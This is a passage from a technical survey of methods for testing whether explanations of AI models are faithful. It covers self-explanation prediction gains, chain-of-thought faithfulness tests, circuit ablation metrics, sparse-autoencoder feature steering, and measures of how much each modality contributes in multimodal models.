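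gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the gain is 0.30. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations mislead the predictors.

The researchers used 7,000 pairs of questions, mostly taken from real records that differed in at most two features. For 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. It averaged 43% for questions about diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models' answers varied between runs. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have achieved a gain of only 78%, compared with the measured 36%.

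Most of the gain remains when a different model writes the explanation. When Mayne and colleagues swapped in explanations by unrelated models that had given the same answer, the gain fell only from 30.2% to 28.0% for Claude 4.5 models and from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 models. Either the models make decisions in similar ways, or a sensible explanation helps predictors whichever model wrote it. Self-explanations had an advantage of 2 to 4 percentage points in every model family, which is evidence of a small amount of self-knowledge.

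A good average score can also hide serious failures. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

### Whether gains carry over between tests

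If these tests measured the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its results on the others. Sun and colleagues checked this with a framework called FaithMATE. They generated several chains for each question, scored them on one test, and trained the model either to imitate the best chain or to prefer it to the worst. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA and LogiQA.

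| Trained on | Measured with | Comparisons that improved |
|---|---|---|
| One of Lanham and colleagues' tests | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | Lanham and colleagues' tests and CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 |
| One of Lanham and colleagues' tests | The other three | 96 of 144 |

Gains usually carried over, but they were small. On OpenBookQA, the share of steps that changed the answer rose by only about 5 percentage points after training directly on the unlearning test. In the last row, training on added mistakes made the paraphrasing result worse in 8 of 12 comparisons. This is the most surprising result, because tests that all interfere with the written chain might be expected to agree best. One possible reason is that a model whose answer changes more easily does better on tests that count a change as success and worse on tests that count it as failure.

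FaithMATE therefore supports reporting several tests, including one that rewards stability. It can't show which test is right, and Sun and colleagues don't claim it does. They left out hint tests because the results depend so much on the judge.

### Validating the tests with edited models

An earlier paper by Zaman and Srivastava, *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, checks the tests on cases where the faithful explanation is known. The researchers edit one copy of a model so that it treats Rihanna as a researcher, and another so that it treats her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer "No" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "She is a researcher" is faithful to the first copy, and "She is a lawyer" is not. The table gives each test's diagnosticity, which here means how often the test scored the faithful explanation higher on fact-checking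 questions like this one.

| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 75% | 42% |
| Filler tokens | 82% | 28% |
| Adding mistakes | 49% | 41% |
| Paraphrasing | 56% | 56% |
| CC-SHAP, for chains of thought | 56% | 60% |
| Whether the explanation helps predict the same answer | 1% | 8% |
| Inserting a random word | 0% | 0% |

Guessing would score 50%. The last two tests give coarse scores, so their low figures probably reflect ties. Ties don't explain the filler test's low score on one model, where it did much worse than guessing. On the other model it did best of all the tests, so a good validation result for one model is weak evidence that a test will work on another. Across four tasks and both models, paraphrasing was the most reliable test, but it beat guessing by a significant margin in only 5 of 8 cases.

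Some of the failures may come from the edits. The researchers checked whether each edited copy assigned a higher probability to the explanation that was supposed to be faithful. It almost always did on the fact-checking questions, but less than half the time on a task about analogies, so low scores there are weak evidence against a test. The main experiments also made the edits by adding new facts to the prompt, and used explanations that the researchers had constructed instead of ones the models wrote. Changing the weights instead gave lower scores that correlated strongly with the original ones, though some tests changed rank.

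The study didn't cover hint tests, unlearning, or predictions about new questions, so their validity hasn't been measured this way. Developers can run the fact-checking version on their own model before relying on a score, because adding a fact to the prompt requires no retraining.

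## Scoring explanations of a model's internal workings

Researchers can also look inside the network and name the parts that produced an answer. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers believe carries out a particular task. The most studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how GPT-2 small, an early language model, finishes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to" with "Anna". The model has 144 attention heads, which move information from one word to another, and Wang and colleagues attributed the task to 26 of them. Some of these heads copy an earlier name to the output, and others stop them from copying the name that occurs twice.

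### Circuit faithfulness

To score a circuit, the evaluator switches off everything outside it and checks how much of the model's behaviour remains. This behaviour is usually measured as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one.

faithfulness = (circuit score − empty score) / (full score − empty score)

The full score comes from the intact network, and the empty score comes from the network with every part switched off. If the full score is 4.0, the empty score is 0.0 and the circuit score is 3.2, the faithfulness is 3.2/4.0, or 80%.

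Switching off a part is called ablation. Later parts still need an input from it, so the evaluator has to supply a replacement value. An unusual value can disturb those later parts, much as a grey patch can disturb an image classifier. The options include zero, the part's average output over many prompts, and its output on another prompt. The choice affects both the circuit score and the empty score, as these invented numbers show.

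| Replacement | Full | Empty | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over many prompts | 4.0 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 80% |
| Value from a prompt where the other name is right | 4.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 60% |
| Zero | 4.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 125% |

A circuit can score above 100% when the parts of the model outside it made the right answer less likely. The circuit then does the task better than the full model, so it isn't an accurate account of the model.

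Scores for real circuits vary as much. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), the 26-head circuit scored 96% when the replacement values were averages and 64% when they came from another prompt. Circuits found by an automatic method called Edge Pruning scored 149% with averages and 100% with values from another prompt. The 26-head circuit was therefore closer to the full model than the Edge Pruning circuits were when averages were used, but further from it when the values came from another prompt.

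Wang and colleagues reported a faithfulness score of 87% for their circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that this score depended on several details of the method. It rose when they cut individual connections instead of whole heads, and when they averaged over more prompts. It fell when they replaced values at every word position instead of only the positions the circuit specifies. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

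The faithfulness percentage also depends on whether scores are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model scores 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, the circuit scores 3.0 and 1.0, and the empty score is zero. Dividing the circuit's average score by the model's gives 2.0/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Miller and colleagues found single prompts with values in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's score is close to zero.

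They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Replacing values with zero also removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the parts that work this out. Averages over similar prompts preserve that information, so the circuit only has to choose the right name. Both figures are correct, but circuits can be compared fairly only if they are tested with the same ablation. A circuit found with one ablation may fail completely with another. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), two circuits for completing Python documentation had an accuracy of zero when the researchers switched from another prompt's values to averages, while a third still scored 0.92.

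### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues also judged their circuit by its completeness and minimality. A circuit is complete if it contains everything that does the task. (This is unrelated to the other use of "completeness", which means that attributions add up.) In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure completeness by switching off the circuit and scoring the rest of the network with the faithfulness formula. A perfect result is 0. If the rest scores 0.4 in the first example, the result is 0.4/4.0, or 10%.

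Faithfulness and completeness correspond to sufficiency and comprehensiveness for rationales, and redundancy in the model can likewise produce a high score on the first and a low score on the second. GPT-2 small, for example, has backup heads that copy the name when the heads that usually do so are switched off. A circuit that omits the backups could be 100% faithful but score poorly on completeness, because the backups would still do the task when the circuit was switched off.

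Minimality requires that a circuit contain no unnecessary parts. Without this requirement, the whole network would score perfectly as a circuit, with a faithfulness of 100% and a completeness of 0. The surest check is to try every smaller subset of the circuit, which is possible only for very small circuits. *Circuit Condensation* retrains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections. On the task with names, the researchers could try every subset in seven cases, and in five of them a smaller subset was also faithful.

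A less demanding check compares the circuit with random sets of connections of the same size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 such sets, and every circuit ranked above all 100. This rules out chance as the explanation for a circuit's rank, but the circuit may still contain unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned criteria like these into statistical tests. Circuits that programmers had written into a model met the criteria well, while circuits discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

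### Reproducing the model's mistakes

A circuit can have a high faithfulness score and still give different answers from the model on most of the prompts the model gets wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. With averages as the replacement, the 26-head circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. There are only two names to choose from, so the circuit gave the right answer on the other 84.8%. Its faithfulness score was still 96% because the model's errors made up less than 1% of the prompts.

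Zhang and colleagues then restored 63 combinations of head and word position that the circuit had left out. On new prompts, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of a similar structure never raised agreement on errors above 41.3%, so the improvement depended on which combinations they restored, not just how many.

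The model's errors may mostly be close calls, which any slight disturbance could reverse, so the researchers compared errors with correct answers that were equally close. The gap shrank on several other tasks, but it remained for every circuit they tested on the task with names. A developer who wants to know why a model fails therefore needs the agreement on errors as well as the faithfulness score.

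### Networks with known circuits

To test whether a method finds the right circuit, researchers need networks whose circuits they know. *Tracr* (2023) describes a program that translates readable code into the weights of a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

Even then, the correct circuit can depend on the ablation. Miller and colleagues examined a Tracr network that calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character. Replacing its value with the value from another text changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both texts, so the connection doesn't belong in the circuit. But if its value is replaced with zero, the position information is lost, so the connection does belong. An earlier study defined the correct circuit using zeros but searched for it using values from other texts,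 and its three search methods all seemed to miss part of the circuit. When the correct circuit was also defined using values from other texts, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

Tracr networks are much simpler than trained ones, and Tracr's developers doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model this way. *InterpBench* (2024) is somewhat more realistic. It contains 85 trained transformers that follow circuits taken from Tracr networks, and one that follows a simplified version of the 26-head circuit.

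The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) combines a network of this sort with four ordinary language models. For the ordinary models, it measures the faithfulness of circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the connections. CPR is the area under the resulting curve, and CMD is the area between the curve and 100%, so a CMD of 0 is best. A circuit with a faithfulness of 125% outperforms the model, which raises CPR, but CMD counts the excess as an error of 0.25. CMD is therefore the better measure of whether circuits describe the model.

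For the network with a known circuit, the benchmark reports AUROC, which is the probability that a method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it. The table compares AUROC with CMD for GPT-2 small on the task with names.

| How the method ranks connections | AUROC, known circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Measured effect of replacing each one with its value from another prompt | 0.28 | 0.02 |
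| Gradient estimate of that effect | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| The same estimate, but with average values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Estimate based on Integrated Gradients | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Measuring each effect directly gave the best CMD but did worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this method sometimes does badly because they ran it on fewer examples, as it is slow, and because it tests each connection alone and so can miss joint effects. The ranking of the two gradient estimates also reverses between CMD and the known circuit. CMD uses values from another prompt, which favours methods that search with the same values, and this advantage disappears on the known circuit. Each column covers only one network, but the results are a reason not to treat a good CMD as proof that a method has found the true circuit.

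Newer methods have improved some of the ablation scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the benchmark. For GPT-2 small, the best entries only equalled the CMD of 0.02 already achieved by measuring each effect directly. One entry raised the highest CPR from 2.30 to 2.43, so on average its circuits favoured the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model did. One entry that did well on most tasks had a CMD of 0.45 for a Llama model on multiple-choice questions, where an older method scored 0.09. None of the new entries has a published result for the known circuit. In 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that RelP, which simplifies the network's non-linear steps before calculating gradients, did better on the benchmark than other attribution methods.

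These benchmarks only test whether a method finds the right parts. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely tested explanations of what those parts do.

### Testing what a learned feature does

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express a model's activations as a sum of many learned directions, called features, only a few of which are active at once. They usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, but such a label doesn't show how the feature affects the model's output.

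Mueller and colleagues test such claims by copying values between inputs. Suppose the claim is that certain features record whether to carry the one in addition. The evaluator runs the model on 17 + 25 but gives those features their values from 30 + 47, which has nothing to carry. If the claim is true, the answer should change from 42 to 32. In Llama 3.1 8B, this prediction held in 55% of cases for autoencoder features at the best layer, 58% for ordinary neurons and 65% for directions trained specifically to represent the carry.

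Another test is steering, or increasing or decreasing a feature while the model runs. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used it in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They ran sentences from film reviews through GPT-2 small and used an autoencoder to represent one layer's activations as 32,768 features. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from these features whether a sentence was positive, and averaged each feature's SHAP value for the probe's output over many sentences.

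They then increased 116 features one at a time and recorded how much GPT-2's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. Each feature had nonzero weight in the probe and was active in at least 5% of sentences. The table gives rank correlations with the effects of steering, ignoring signs in the first column and including them in the second.

| Predictor | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
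|---|---|---|
| Average SHAP value | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410 |

SHAP gave some indication of which features had large effects, though a correlation of 0.256 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in ranks. It gave no usable indication of whether a feature made GPT-2 more positive or more negative, while the probe's weights did so without extra work.

The formula for SHAP values in a linear probe suggests why:

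average SHAP value = weight × (average activation in the test sentences − average activation in the background sentences)

The test and background sentences come from the same collection of reviews, so a feature's average differs little between them, and the sign of the difference is largely due to chance. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and averages 0.30 in the test sentences. Its SHAP value is −0.04 if the background average is 0.32, but +0.04 if another background sample averages 0.28, even though increasing the feature raises the probe's output in both cases.

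The result therefore doesn't show that SHAP misdescribed the probe. Like the attributions for income in the lending models, the SHAP values compare the inputs with a baseline and don't measure the effect of increasing an input. GPT-2 might also use the features differently from the probe, but the probe's weights predicted direction fairly well, so they contained information that was missing from the averaged SHAP values. SHAP values for individual sentences predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.144 when the researchers switched off active features, compared with −0.311 for the averages.

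The evidence for importance is also fragile. The study covers one model, one autoencoder and one task. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the analysis on random sets of 20 features, no correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In another experiment, they edited sentences and checked whether SHAP could identify the features whose activation changed. The AUROC was 0.792 when they added a positive or negative clause, but 0.520, close to chance, when they deleted the word that expressed the sentiment.

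An explainer that ranks features by importance but gets the signs of their effects wrong can shortlist features for testing, but a developer shouldn't use it to decide which ones to increase. Suppose the developer wants more positive text and increases ten features with high positive SHAP values, each of which can move the model's preference by 0.1. If five of the signs are wrong, the effects cancel, and the developer may conclude that the features don't matter. Steering each shortlisted feature in both directions would reveal the wrong signs. Evaluators should report size and direction separately, because a metric that uses only absolute changes, such as PGI, can't detect a wrong sign.

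Steering can also give misleading results. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a programming error pushed a feature the wrong way, into a range where the output could not fall any further, so a real effect was measured as exactly 0.0. Testing features one at a time can miss their combined effect. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) suppressed three features one at a time and the model still wrote normally on unrelated tasks, but when they suppressed all three together, it produced only placeholder text. They recommend steering features both individually and together, at several strengths, and comparing the results with those from steering in a random direction, because a strong enough push in any direction can change what a model writes.

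## Measuring how much each modality contributed

Many models now take more than one kind of input, or modality, such as an X-ray together with a written report. A developer may want to know how much the X-ray contributes, which could mean any of three things:

- How many more patients does the model classify correctly because it has the X-rays?
- How far did one patient's X-ray move the model score for that patient?
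- How much do the X-rays reveal about the diagnosis, whether or not the model uses them?

How much a model relies on a modality can differ from how informative that modality is. An informative X-ray may have no effect on a model's scores, while an uninformative one may change them a lot without improving accuracy.

### How a 50/50 split can mislead

Suppose a model gives a diagnosis a score of 0.5 with no input and 1.0 with both the X-ray and the report. Its score with only one of them depends on how it combines the two. The table shows three possibilities (the numbers are invented).

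| | Synergy | Additive | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score with either one alone | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Score with both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Interaction | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Fall if one is removed | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Two inputs are synergistic when they are useful only together. *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* (Yang, Wang and Hu, 2025) gives the example of sarcasm, which people can detect when a positive expression comes with a negative tone. Inputs are redundant when either one is enough, as when the report already states what the X-ray shows.

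The interaction is the score with both inputs, minus the scores with each input alone, plus the score with neither. For synergy, this is 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5.

The Shapley values are the same in all three columns. With synergy, the X-ray raises the score by 0.5 only if it is added second, and with redundancy only if it is added first, so the average is 0.25 either way. It is therefore correct in every column to say that each modality contributed 50%, but a hospital can't tell from that figure whether it could do without the X-ray. Removing the X-ray would lower the score by the whole 0.5 in the first column and not at all in the last.

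*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the three cases by reporting three signed numbers: the effect of adding the image alone, the effect of adding the text alone, and the interaction. When the image and text are redundant, these are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Shapley values don't show the difference between the cases because they split the interaction equally, as they did with the two credit factors.

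### Accuracy over a dataset

A simple way to answer the first question is to spoil one modality and count the extra errors. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, do this for models that answer questions about pictures. They keep each question but give the model a picture from a randomly chosen test example, repeating this five times per question. The score is

perceptual score = (accuracy − accuracy with the modality shuffled) / Z

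where Z makes scores comparable. It is either the model's own accuracy or 1 minus the accuracy of always giving the commonest answer. A negative score means that the model does better with the wrong pictures.

Suppose the most common answer is correct 40% of the time. Model A is 80% accurate and model B is 60% accurate, and both fall to 40% when the pictures are shuffled. With the second choice of Z, A scores 0.40/0.60 = 0.67 and B scores 0.20/0.60 = 0.33. Gat and colleagues recommend dividing by the model's accuracy to measure reliance on the modality separately from skill. This gives 0.50 for A and 0.33 for B, so the more accurate model still scores higher, even though both models lost their entire advantage over always giving the most common answer.

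Shuffling also differs from removal because the model receives a wrong picture instead of none. In the redundancy case, removing the X-ray would not change the diagnosis, but substituting another patient's X-ray could, because it might contradict the report. *SHAPE* (2022) points out that replacements from the same class and from a different class have opposing effects, which a single average hides, so it scores them separately.

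Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, object to using accuracy at all. If a model misreads a picture and answers wrongly, and also answers wrongly without the picture, its accuracy doesn't change even though it relied on the picture. Similarly, a model that checks whether captions match pictures correctly answers "no match" when given a photograph of a dog and a caption about a cat. It will probably give the same answer for any other unrelated picture, so the image again seems not to matter. These objections show that accuracy can't measure influence on an output. They don't undermine the perceptual score as an answer to the first question, since a misread picture adds nothing to accuracy.

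The perceptual score doesn't show whether a model gained accuracy by combining the modalities or by using each one separately. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, test this with a method called EMAP. It replaces the model with the closest possible sum of a function of the text and a function of the image, and measures how much accuracy that costs. For a text t and an image v, the new score is

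EMAP(t, v) = average score of t with every image + average score of v with every text − average score of all pairs

Suppose a model gives a post a score of 1 if it is sarcastic and 0 if it is sincere:

| | Photo of sunshine | Photo of rain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lovely weather" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "Awful weather" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

EMAP changes every score to 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the scores no longer distinguish sarcastic posts from sincere ones. If the original scores had been a sum of a text part and an image part, EMAP would have left them unchanged.

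Hessel and Lee applied EMAP to LXMERT, an early vision-language model, on questions designed to require both the picture and the text. Removing the interactions between the two lowered its accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5%, compared with 23.4% for always giving the most common answer. On seven tasks not designed this way, mostly about social media posts, removing the interactions often lowered performance only slightly or not at all. This was true even where a model capable of interactions had outperformed a simpler one, so better accuracy from a more complex model is not evidence that it combines the modalities.

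EMAP requires running the model on every text paired with every image, which takes 250,000 runs for 500 examples. Most of these pairs never occur in the data, so the averages include the model's outputs on odd combinations.

### Effects on a single output

MM-SHAP, the alternative that Parcalabescu and Frank propose, uses the model's output whether or not the answer is right. It treats each word and each image patch as a feature, estimates their Shapley values φ, and calculates

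text share = Σ|φ| over the words / Σ|φ| over the words and patches

The image share is what remains after subtracting the text share. The method removes a feature by replacing a word with a mask token or setting a patch's pixels to zero. An input with 16 patches and 14 words has over a billion subsets of features, and the method samples 61 of them.

The vertical bars in the formula cause a problem. Suppose an image has 50 patches and its caption has five words:

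| | Shapley values | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 25 patches at +0.01, 25 at −0.01 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Text | 5 words at +0.10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

MM-SHAP gives each modality a 50% share, although the words account for the entire net rise in the score. If the evaluator merged the patches into 25 pairs, each with one positive and one negative value, the image's share could drop to zero without any change to the model.

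Parcalabescu and Frank ignore the signs because they want to know whether a feature is active, whichever way it pushes the prediction. If half of a picture supports an answer and the other half counts against it, the model has used the picture even though the effects cancel. But small values can also be sampling errors. Positive and negative errors tend to cancel in an ordinary sum but accumulate in a sum of absolute values, which favours the modality with more features. An evaluator can check for this by sampling more subsets and seeing whether a modality's share shrinks, which would mean that part of it was noise.

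Parcalabescu and Frank use more and smaller patches for longer texts, which makes the two modalities similar in length but doesn't restore the signs of the contributions. Hasić and colleagues tested MM-SHAP on a classifier trained to use only the image, and MM-SHAP ranked the image first for just 28% of inputs.

Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025), in *What are You Looking at?*, use a simpler measure for medical models. They mask one part of the input at a time, such as an image patch, a word or a table entry, and record the absolute change in the output. Adding up the changes within a modality and averaging over patients gives d, and then

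image share = d(image) / [d(image) + d(text)]

If each modality in the opening example is a single part, this gives a 50/50 split for both synergy and the additive case. For redundancy, both changes are zero, so there is nothing to divide. Redundancy can also occur within an image, where masking one small patch has little effect if its neighbours contain the same information. Gapp and colleagues warn that overly small patches make the image's contribution look smaller than it is.

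### Measuring the interaction

InterSHAP, from Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, treats each whole modality as one feature. For two modalities, their definition simplifies to

InterSHAP = |interaction| / (|effect of image alone| + |effect of text alone| + |interaction|)

This gives 100% for synergy, 0% for the additive case and 0.5/1.5 = 33% for redundancy. The three mechanisms get different scores in this example, but a score of 33% could also come from a weaker synergy, because the formula drops the sign of the interaction.

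The dataset-level version averages each effect over all examples before taking absolute values. Suppose the model shows synergy on half the examples and redundancy on the other half. The interactions of +0.5 and −0.5 average to zero and the separate effects average to 0.25, as in the additive case, so InterSHAP is 0%. A second version calculates the percentage for each example before averaging, and would give 67%. Wenderoth and colleagues recommend the first version for an overall score and the second for individual examples.

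The score also depends on what replaces a missing modality. In *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026) studied models that predict how long patients with a brain tumour will survive. For one model, the interaction share was 3.0% when they used the average patient's values, 3.5% with another patient's values and 12.1% with zeros. They attribute the higher share with zeros to zeros being unlike any real input.

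Some methods measure interactions between individual image patches and words. *MultiSHAP* (2025) calculates a value for every pair, positive for synergy and negative for conflict or redundancy. In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) developed a related method for models that rate how well a picture matches a text. They point out that ordinary heatmaps can't show such interactions because they score each feature separately.

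When two modalities are each treated as a whole, the clearest way to report their contributions is to give the model's scores with neither input, with each input alone, and with both. This takes four runs of the model per example, and readers can use the four scores to calculate the Shapley values, the signed interaction and the effect of removing either modality.

### Information in the data

Researchers can also ask what the data would allow a model to learn. Information decomposition divides the information about the label into four parts: redundant information R, which either modality provides; unique information U, which only one provides; and synergistic information S, which requires both. With I for mutual information, as in the analysis of masks for ROAR, the parts satisfy

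I(image; label) = R + U(image)

I(text; label) = R + U(text)

I(image and text; label) = R + U(image) + U(text) + S

These three equations have four unknowns, so researchers need a further definition. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (Amit, Kashyap and colleagues, 2025) uses a common one. It considers every pairing of images with texts that preserves the relation between image and label and the relation between text and label. S is how much more information the real pairing gives about the label than the least informative of these pairings.

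The table gives the exact values in bits for three simple datasets in which the image and the text each show one coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1.

| Label | R | U (each) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| The toss, which is the same in both | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether two independent tosses differ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Whether at least one of two independent tosses is 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.50 |

The last row shows that the three questions can have different answers for the same model. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one toss is 1, and 0 otherwise. EMAP changes its scores for the four possible pairs from 0, 1, 1 and 1 to 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.25. With a threshold of 0.5, every answer is still right, so interactions add nothing to accuracy. For the single input where both tosses are 1, with 0 as the baseline, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which means redundancy. Most of the information in the data, however,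 is synergistic. All three results are correct, so a report of "synergy" or "redundancy" can't be interpreted unless it also states which question was asked.

A contribution score based on these parts can hide them again. Amit and colleagues define a modality's contribution as its share of the unique information:

text share = U(text) / [U(text) + U(image)]

In all three rows of the table, this is zero divided by zero. In a test with two independent random inputs, the score was near 50/50 both when the output was their sum and when it was their product, so it doesn't show how a model combines its inputs.

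For real images and texts, researchers have to estimate the parts, and their choice of variables affects what they measure. Amit and colleagues group a model's internal representations into clusters and use its output representations in place of the label, so their results describe the model more than the data. Yang and colleagues estimate the parts for individual examples, where a modality can provide negative information by pointing to the wrong label.

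### Results for vision-language and video models

Amit and colleagues applied their score to four vision-language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Text's share of the unique information ranged from 48.6% to 65.2% across five benchmarks. By their definition, this is a mild preference for text, but the percentages exclude all information that the modalities share or produce jointly.

Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, compared two measures of modality contribution on multiple-choice questions about videos. They estimated a Shapley value for every frame and every word, treating the question and the answer options as separate modalities. The first measure adds up the absolute values in each modality, as MM-SHAP does. The second averages them before calculating the shares, so that having more frames or words doesn't in itself increase a modality's share.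 The table shows the results for 50 questions from EgoSchema, a collection of videos filmed from the camera wearer's viewpoint.

| Model | Frames | Video's share, summed values | Video's share, average per feature | Accuracy | Accuracy without video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 16 | 11% | 30% | 56% | 38% |
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 15% | 16% | 72% | 46% |
| LongVA | 128 | 12% | 7% | 48% | 38% |
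| VideoLLaMA3 | up to 180 | 30% | 14% | 70% | 44% |

VideoLLaMA3 relies on video the most by the first measure, and VideoLLaMA2 by the second. Pollard and Wray conclude that the models undervalue frames compared with text. But we would expect a low value per frame even from a model that uses the video well, because neighbouring frames often show nearly the same thing and Shapley values divide the credit among them. Accuracy without video is easier to interpret. When the video was removed, LLaVA-Video and VideoLLaMA3 each lost 26 percentage points of accuracy, or 13 of the 50 questions, despite their different shares.

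The answer options received 56% to 75% of the summed values for these four models. Pollard and Wray think this suggests that the task is largely about telling the options apart, and removing the question lowered scores by at most 6 points. However, the models had to reply with a letter, which means nothing without the options, so any model would depend heavily on them. When the researchers added wrong options taken from other questions, the options' share per feature fell and the video's share rose. The shares therefore depend on the test format as well as the model.

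A larger image share doesn't make a model better. Gapp and colleagues trained four networks to identify lung conditions from chest X-rays and written reports. The table gives each network's image share, based on summed absolute changes in the output, and its AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Image part and text part of the network | Image share | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer and Llama 2 | 13% | 0.966 |
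| ResNet and Llama 2 | 18% | 0.927 |
| Vision transformer and small network | 2% | 0.904 |
| ResNet and small network | 59% | 0.892 |

The network with the most balanced shares did worst, even compared with the same kind of small network using only the report, which had an AUC of 0.921. Networks that used only the X-rays reached at most 0.677, so relying mainly on the text was reasonable here. On another task, predicting relapse from head and neck scans and patient records, one network had an image share of 0.00 and another had 0.65. The first is a clear case of unimodal collapse, in which a model that receives several modalities uses only one.

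Hasić and colleagues tested a commercial model, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, on 47 published skin cases. They first edited the picture and the description to change the model's answer, then restored the originals separately and together. The shares below use the absolute size of each effect.

| Length of description | Image alone | Text alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 41.8% | 29.8% | 28.4% |
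| Medium | 24.8% | 36.9% | 38.3% |
| Long | 16.1% | 52.7% | 31.2% |

They conclude that the model relies more on text when given more of it. The pattern is consistent with this, but the groups contain different cases, and those with long descriptions may also have less informative pictures. Testing the same cases with shortened descriptions would distinguish between the two explanations.

The interaction shares are far larger than those in Swift and colleagues' study of brain tumours, where four ways of combining tissue images with gene activity gave shares of 3.0% to 4.8%. Even a model that multiplies the two inputs together had a share of 3.7%. Swift and colleagues conclude that the models mostly add up separate evidence. However, their printed formula differs from the original InterSHAP and would give 33% instead of 100% for pure synergy. They report 99.7% for artificial data of that kind,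 so their software may have used the original definition. If it used the printed formula, switching to the original would roughly double the shares, but they would still be small.

Other researchers use InterSHAP as evidence that a new training method makes models combine modalities more. *InfMasking* (2026) reports that the interaction share rose from 0.25% to 8.91% on one collection of memes and from 3.81% to 6.73% on another. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports a rise from 5.78% to 7.32% for detecting humour and from 1.34% to 2.54% for hospital records, and calls this strong evidence of complementary interactions. *MSCR* (2026) reports increases for models that use sound and video. But because InterSHAP ignores the sign of the interaction, a model that had learned to treat the modalities as substitutes could show the same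 rise. Comparing the average signed interaction before and after training would show which had happened.

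## Testing explanations that span several modalities

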